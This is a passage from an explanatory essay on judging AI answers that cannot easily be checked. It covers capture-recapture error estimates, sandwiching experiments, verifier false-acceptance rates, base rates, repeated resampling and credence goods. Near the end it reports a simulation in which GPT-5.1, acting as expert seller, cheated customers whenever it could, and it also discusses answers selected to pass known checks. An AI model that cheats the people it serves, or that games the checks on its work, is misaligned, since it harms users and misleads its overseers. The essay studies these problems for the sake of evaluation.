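The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reviewer found it. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the report has another 12 errors that neither reviewer could notice, because both learned the same wrong definition. The lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 42 and 17 errors remain undetected.

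The estimate can be far too low even if the reviewers have never met. Suppose a report has 20 easy errors, each of which a reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, each of which a reviewer catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 20 errors, and about 16 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which suggests that almost nothing is left, when about 16 errors remain. (Reviewers who divide up the work cause the opposite problem. If one checks the algebra and the other checks the references, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate becomes enormous.)

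AI reviewers can miss the same error many times. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a proof of a number theory conjecture that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with three leading models found nothing wrong with an early draft. Liu and colleagues then ran OSVerify, a program in which one AI agent proposes possible errors and another tests each one. OSVerify found an error that affected three places in the proof, even though it used an older model than some of the earlier checks. Liu helped develop OSVerify and also worked on the proof, so this is a favourable example. The two-reviewer formula would not have helped, because it divides zero by zero when neither reviewer lists any errors.

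Disagreement between judges is more informative. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had four AI models judge attempts at 82 open problems in mathematics and physics. The judges accepted 15, 13, 9 and 9 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts as full solutions, so at least six of their verdicts must be wrong. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted more answers from the two OpenAI models than any other judge did, and fewer from each of the other five models. It may favour answers that resemble its own, or it may be the best judge of the four. Nobody can tell which from these counts, because the problems have no answer key.

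### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, an experiment on a task where an AI system is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the system to do or grade the task, without help from the experts, until they are satisfied with the results. The experts then mark the results, and the errors they find are those the non-experts' method missed.

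In a simplified 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues had people answer questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, then checked their answers against answer keys instead of asking experts. People with the chatbot scored 75% on exam questions and 77% on questions about stories, compared with published estimates of 90% and 93.5% for experts. Their overconfidence is more worrying for an evaluator. The researchers combined the four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. On 84 exam questions the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

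The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could have taught them to use the chatbot better. A real evaluator gets no such feedback. The feedback seems to have made little difference, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people with little programming expertise who ask an AI system to build software for them.

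Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the AI system, and such experts are becoming harder to find. For 97 of the 319 questions in Recchia and colleagues' medical set, neither of the two assigned clinicians reached the official answer. Almost all the AI models they tested, which dated from early 2025 or before, judged the answers better than individual clinicians did. Human experts clearly outperformed every model on only one test set, which covered the grammar of Lojban, an invented language with few speakers.

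A successful experiment shows that a method helps non-experts supervise a system whose answers experts can still mark. Evaluators can only assume that the same method would help experts supervise a system that surpasses them, because nobody could mark the results.

### From solved problems to unsolved ones

An evaluator can also measure how well a check works on problems with known answers and assume it works as well on unsolved ones. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *UQ* with 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They first tested their AI checkers on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, without showing the checkers the answer key.

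The reported percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers were right. The best checker required two models to approve an answer over several rounds. It accepted only 24 of the 435 wrong answers (5.5%), but it also accepted only 16 of the 65 right ones, so 60% of the answers it accepted were wrong. When simply asked whether each answer was correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 386 of the wrong ones.

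Overall accuracy is misleading here because the best checker gave the correct verdict on 85% of the answers, while a program that rejected everything would have scored 87%. The test also showed that simple AI checkers tend to overrate answers from their own model or closely related models, which is one possible explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on the open problems.

The researchers then ran a three-stage checker on AI answers to the 500 unsolved questions, and it approved at least one answer to 144 of them. By September 2025, people had checked the answers to 91 of these questions, and only 10 had a correct answer. Many of the wrong answers cited references that didn't exist. The 11% success rate may be too low, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so people settled more of the wrong ones. If the answers to all 53 unchecked questions were right,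 the rate would be 44%.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the checker got worse, since fewer answers to unsolved questions are right in the first place. If the best checker kept its error rates from the exam but the share of all answers that are right fell from 13% to 2%, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 40% to about 8%.

But error rates can also get worse on harder problems. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared OSVerify with voting, in which one model judges each proof many times. They used proofs whose correctness they already knew. The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method passed when allowed to reject at most 5% of the right ones.

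| Method and model | Competition problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 64% |
| OSVerify, gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 42% |
| Voting, GPT-5 mini | 42% | 57% |
| OSVerify, GPT-5 mini | 17% | 40% |

All four let through more wrong proofs on the research problems than on the competition problems. OSVerify with GPT-5 mini missed about one wrong proof in six on competition problems and two in five on research problems, so testing it only on competition problems would have made it look more reliable than it was on research problems. The researchers deliberately chose weak models to imitate checking work that is beyond the checker, so stronger models may miss fewer. An evaluator facing unsolved problems would also have to guess how strict to make the check, because applying the 5% limit requires knowing which proofs are right.

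Evaluators can sometimes have people recheck a sample of real verdicts. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained AI research agents with automatically written programs that graded their answers. People rechecked 110 of the programs' verdicts and agreed with 108. The other two were false acceptances.

The false acceptance rate can't be calculated from the 98% agreement alone, because it depends on how many of the answers were wrong. The programs accepted 4% of the wrong answers if there were 50, but 20% if there were only 10. An earlier inspection of 50 grading programs suggests why mistakes might lean towards acceptance. Six contained errors in applying the grading criteria, and a typical fault was failing to reject an answer that cited no sources.

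### Waiting for the outcome

Evaluators can check some answers just by waiting for the outcome. An election forecast turns out right or wrong on a known date, and a bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid their loans.

Researchers can also use problems whose solutions will be published later. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their current research. According to Scientific American, they published their own solutions only after AI companies and amateurs had tried to solve the problems. Even then, experts had to judge the AI proofs, because a correct proof may look nothing like the published one. Liu reports that a majority of the assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia.

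Early results can make a check look better than it is. About half of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release had not been verified, according to Liu. The company retracted three papers and revised fourteen within days, or 2.4% in total. That figure counts only the errors that people had already found. When Liu and colleagues ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI papers about central problems, it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held.

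Evaluators never see some outcomes, such as how well a hospital would have worked on a site the city didn't choose. Some errors cause harm that nobody traces back to them. Most Pentium owners, for example, would never have known that a division was wrong. Outcomes can also come too late to be useful. If a treatment plan takes ten years to show results, the error rate will describe an AI system that nobody uses any more.

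Waiting also reveals little about rejected answers, because people seldom act on them. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Peltz had to test Co-Scientist's drugs to learn that two of them worked. To measure false rejections, an evaluator has to pay to test a random sample of the answers that failed the check.

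## When does accepting a "better than nothing" answer let errors through?

Accepting fallible answers lets errors through mainly when right answers are rare, because even a good check then passes more wrong answers than right ones. The harm depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

There is often a strong case for accepting a "better than nothing" answer. If the deputy head has no timetable on the first day of term, 1,400 pupils have nowhere to go, so a timetable with too many idle hours is far better than none. Peltz could reasonably try the drugs Co-Scientist suggested because a useless one would waste only some laboratory time.

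Checking can make results worse if a wrong answer does no more harm than a missing one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed public records of an AI agent's attempts to fix real software faults. Submitting one attempt per fault fixed 32.5% of the faults. Submitting that attempt only when an AI checker rated it at least 50% likely to be right fixed 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and nothing replaced them. But this score counts a wrong fix the same as a missing one, and a software team that installed the wrong fixes would have to deal with the consequences.

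### How reliable is an accepted answer?

Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the share of right answers that the check accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then *pt* of all answers are right and accepted, and (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a check accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers.

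| Base rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 1% | 95 | 990 | 9% |

The check is equally good in all three rows, so an evaluator who learned to trust it on textbook exercises gets no warning when the problems become harder and most accepted answers are wrong. In practice *f* may rise too, as it did when OSVerify moved from competition problems to research problems.

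Base rates near 1% do occur. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried an AI system on 700 conjectures listed as open in the Erdős collection. After AI screening and expert review, they had apparently new solutions to five, or 0.7%. They also found that eight others already had solutions in the literature. At a base rate of 0.7%, only about 6% of the answers accepted by the check in the table would be right.

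Evaluators often don't know what share of attempted problems a system solves. Epoch AI calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because developers seldom announce the problems their systems fail on.

### When is an accepted answer worth using?

Let *V* be the value of a right answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. The loss includes the time people spend building on the wrong answer, and the chance that they stop looking for the right one. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, using it gains *qV* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average. This is positive when

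*q* > *L* / (*V* + *L*).

If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains, the evaluator should accept answers that are more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%. Here is the total gain or loss from using every accepted answer in the previous table:

| Base rate | Share of accepted answers that are right | *L* = *V* | *L* = 9*V* |
|---|---|---|---|
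| 50% | 90% | +4,250*V* | +250*V* |
| 5% | 33% | −475*V* | −8,075*V* |
| 1% | 9% | −895*V* | −8,815*V* |

The gain of 250*V* becomes a loss of 200*V* if the check accepts 11% of wrong answers instead of 10%, and few evaluators can estimate *f* that precisely.

A cheap follow-up test lowers the threshold for accepting an answer. Suppose a laboratory can test a drug for £10,000, and a drug that works is worth £1 million. Any candidate with more than a 1% chance of working is then worth testing. A list on which only 9% of the drugs work would be very valuable to this laboratory, but a doctor could not prescribe from it.

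Doctors use the same threshold to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's version, 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one. Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients weigh harms for themselves, so two people with the same chance of disease can reasonably make different choices. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of another test. The doctor then has two thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing, and one between testing and treating. An evaluator with a doubtful answer can likewise get a better check instead of deciding at once.

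Many AI benchmarks give the same score for a wrong answer as for no answer. This sets *L* to zero, so a guess is always worth making. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), for example, compares teams in the second round of First Proof by how many of the ten problems they passed. One team submitted nothing for one problem, which counted against it as much as a wrong proof would have. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model how confident it must be before answering and setting the penalty to match. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses nine points.

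### Trying again until something passes

If a check rejects an answer, the evaluator can ask for another. Iyengar gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer within *N* attempts, assuming every attempt at a problem has the same chance of being right. That chance is the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes, which is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup> if each attempt has a probability *s* of passing.

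Take the 5% base rate and the same check, so that an attempt passes 14.25% of the time. For 10,000 problems, the results are roughly these:

| Maximum attempts per problem | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 950 | 8,575 |
| 10 | 2,620 | 5,230 | 2,150 |
| 50 | 3,330 | 6,660 | 5 |

With 50 attempts, almost every problem has an accepted answer, but still only one in three of those answers is right. If *L* = *V*, the extra attempts increase the loss from 475*V* to about 3,330*V*.

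When some problems are harder than others, accepted answers become less reliable with each further attempt. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of being right on half the problems and a 1% chance on the other half. About 76% of the answers that pass on the first attempt are right. By the tenth attempt, most of the easy problems already have an accepted answer, and only 10% of the answers that pass are right. An evaluator should therefore ask how many attempts came before the one being graded.

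Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this with real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write many solutions to short programming exercises, checked them with each exercise's original tests, and used a much larger set of hidden tests as a proxy for correctness. One function was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

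They then gave one point for accepting a correct program, zero if no program passed, and a penalty for accepting a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, all four models they highlight scored best with a limit of five attempts or fewer, even though extra attempts did not themselves lower the score. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts scored best. Accepted programs became less reliable much faster for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

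Even with unlimited attempts, a weak model's accuracy also cannot exceed the share of its accepted answers that are right. If 80% of its passing programs are right, it will never match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues make an exception for proof checkers. If *f* is zero, every accepted answer is right and another attempt only takes more time, which helps explain why AI systems have done so well with Lean.

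Later work separates finding a right answer from recognising it. Iyengar reports that a small model given thousands of attempts at competition mathematics problems produced at least one right answer to 98% of them, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that the first figure depends on what the model can ever produce, while the second depends on whether its most common answer is right. Without a good check, an evaluator can't use the right answers among the model's attempts.

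### How selection and training weaken a check

The false acceptance rate depends on the generator as well as the check. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same programming exercises and tests. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's accepted programs can still be more reliable, because fewer of its programs are wrong. Suppose every right program passes, and the weaker model gets 10% of the exercises right while the stronger one gets 90%. Then 88% of the weaker model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the stronger model's. But if the stronger model is given problems it gets right only 10% of the time, and 31% of its wrong programs still pass, only 26% of its accepted programs are right. People tend to give stronger models harder problems, so an evaluator should measure *f* again after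 changing the model or the task.

Checks that give a score are easier to adjust than sets of pass-or-fail tests, which have no pass mark to move. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 programs that score mathematics answers passed more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the pass mark for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed.

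A check can become useless when answers are selected for passing it. Suppose a contractor has the evaluator's tests, runs them privately and submits only programs that pass. Every wrong program the evaluator receives will then pass too, so *f* is 100% and the evaluator learns nothing by running the tests again. The evaluator needs some tests that the contractor has not seen.

Training can have a similar effect. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% after training. If half of all answers were right and evaluators accepted 95% of those, this rise would lower the share of accepted answers that are right from 70% to 59%.

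Adding more checks of the same kind may not help. *Verification Trap* (2026) describes an experiment that used AI-written tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. When the tests shared the programs' false premise, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely reduced how often a wrong program was chosen over a right one.

Adding AI judges had mixed results in Iyengar's data. On mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised false acceptances from 51% to 53% and correct acceptances from 93% to 96%. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut false acceptances by a quarter. More judges make accepted answers more reliable only if they reduce the false acceptance rate, *f*, relative to the correct acceptance rate, *t*. An evaluator can test this on questions with known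 answers.

### Code that passes its tests but is not ready to use

Programmers usually want more from code than a passed test. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed all the hidden tests written by the original programmers in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to add to the project. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not work properly.

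These four attempts might still have been better than nothing. METR estimated that repairing each would take 26 minutes on average, while the original programmers spent about 78 minutes on a task. The estimate is rough and covers only the repairs. METR separately found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI, so the value of a draft depends on what the programmer would otherwise have done.

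METR (2026) reports a larger study in which four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who wrote them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. Some of the rejected AI changes were only badly written, but others failed to fix the problem or broke something else. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old.

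Newer models still fall short on difficult work. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 met the standard for acceptance on 13.4% of the hardest tasks in a benchmark by Cognition. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to confirm one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR's maintainers checked 27 issues for this problem and found it in only one.

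### Credence goods

A maintainer can recognise bad code by reading it, but buyers of some services can't judge the quality even after using them. Economists call these services *credence goods*, a term Darby and Karni introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter contrast them with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it.

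Car repairs are a standard example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* notes that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing, so the driver never learns that a repair was unnecessary. A bad outcome can be just as uninformative, because a tooth that was healthy at the last check-up may start to hurt later.

Knowledge seems to protect buyers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, though doctors' families may also be healthier. The article describes two remedies. *Verifiability* lets the buyer confirm what the expert did, for instance by asking the mechanic for the old part. *Liability* makes the expert responsible for solving the problem. An AI system's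 logs provide verifiability, since they can show that it ran a test but not that it was the right test.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 as both the experts and the customers. The experts tried to cheat the customers whenever they could, unless they were instructed to care about them. In one-off dealings, liability brought the customers back to the market. Over 16 rounds, most customers bought anyway because prices fell, but the cheating continued, and being able to recognise an expert from earlier rounds did not reliably help them. Erlei and Meub also note that liability is often hard to enforce outside a simulation, because nobody can prove that the expert was negligent.

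If users can't recognise a bad answer afterwards, they can't learn from experience how often an AI adviser is wrong, even if the adviser has no motive to cheat.

Google's scheduling rule avoided the problem because the company could measure how much capacity the new rule recovered compared with the old one. That comparison is much harder for a hospital that asks an AI system which patients can stop taking blood thinners. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 of these patients would have a clot within a year under the old policy, and the AI system's advice raises this to 60. No doctor can tell which ten clots the advice caused. Chance alone commonly moves the total by about seven up or down, so the increase may not show up in the hospital's records. A trial would need roughly 8,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

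Safety judgements can be harder still to test. If an AI system wrongly declares a chemical plant safe when it has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one. The managers may then reasonably feel that experience has proved the system right.

### When is acceptance defensible?

The evaluator should first know what would happen without the answer. "Better than nothing" is a low standard if the real alternative is last year's timetable or a competent doctor. In that case, *V* and *L* should measure the difference from that alternative. It also helps if the alternative remains available. Google could reinstall its old rule, but a school that has dismissed the only person who can build a timetable by hand may have to keep using the program after it goes wrong.

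The possible loss also has to be limited. Google's rule could at worst waste some capacity. But if a wrong answer does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, the evaluator needs to be more than 99.9% sure an answer is right before accepting it. Even if half the answers are right, a check that accepts 95% of the right ones would have to accept fewer than one in a thousand of the wrong ones.

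Failures should become visible soon enough to act on. In February 2026, OpenAI thought its proof for the second First Proof problem was probably right, then changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and others analysed the proof. If failures would otherwise stay hidden, the evaluator can pay experts to recheck a random sample of accepted answers, or keep a comparison group that does not use the AI system's advice.

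Finally, one error should not affect every user at once. Suppose 1,000 schools use timetabling programs that each have a 1% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, about ten schools will be affected, and they can get help from their neighbours. If all the schools use the same program, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will be affected together, leaving no school able to help. The average number of affected schools is ten in both cases. Early Pentium chips had a shared fault of this kind, with the same five table entries missing from every chip. Ten schools could reduce the risk by using the program for a term before the rest adopt it, if a term is long enough for the fault to show.
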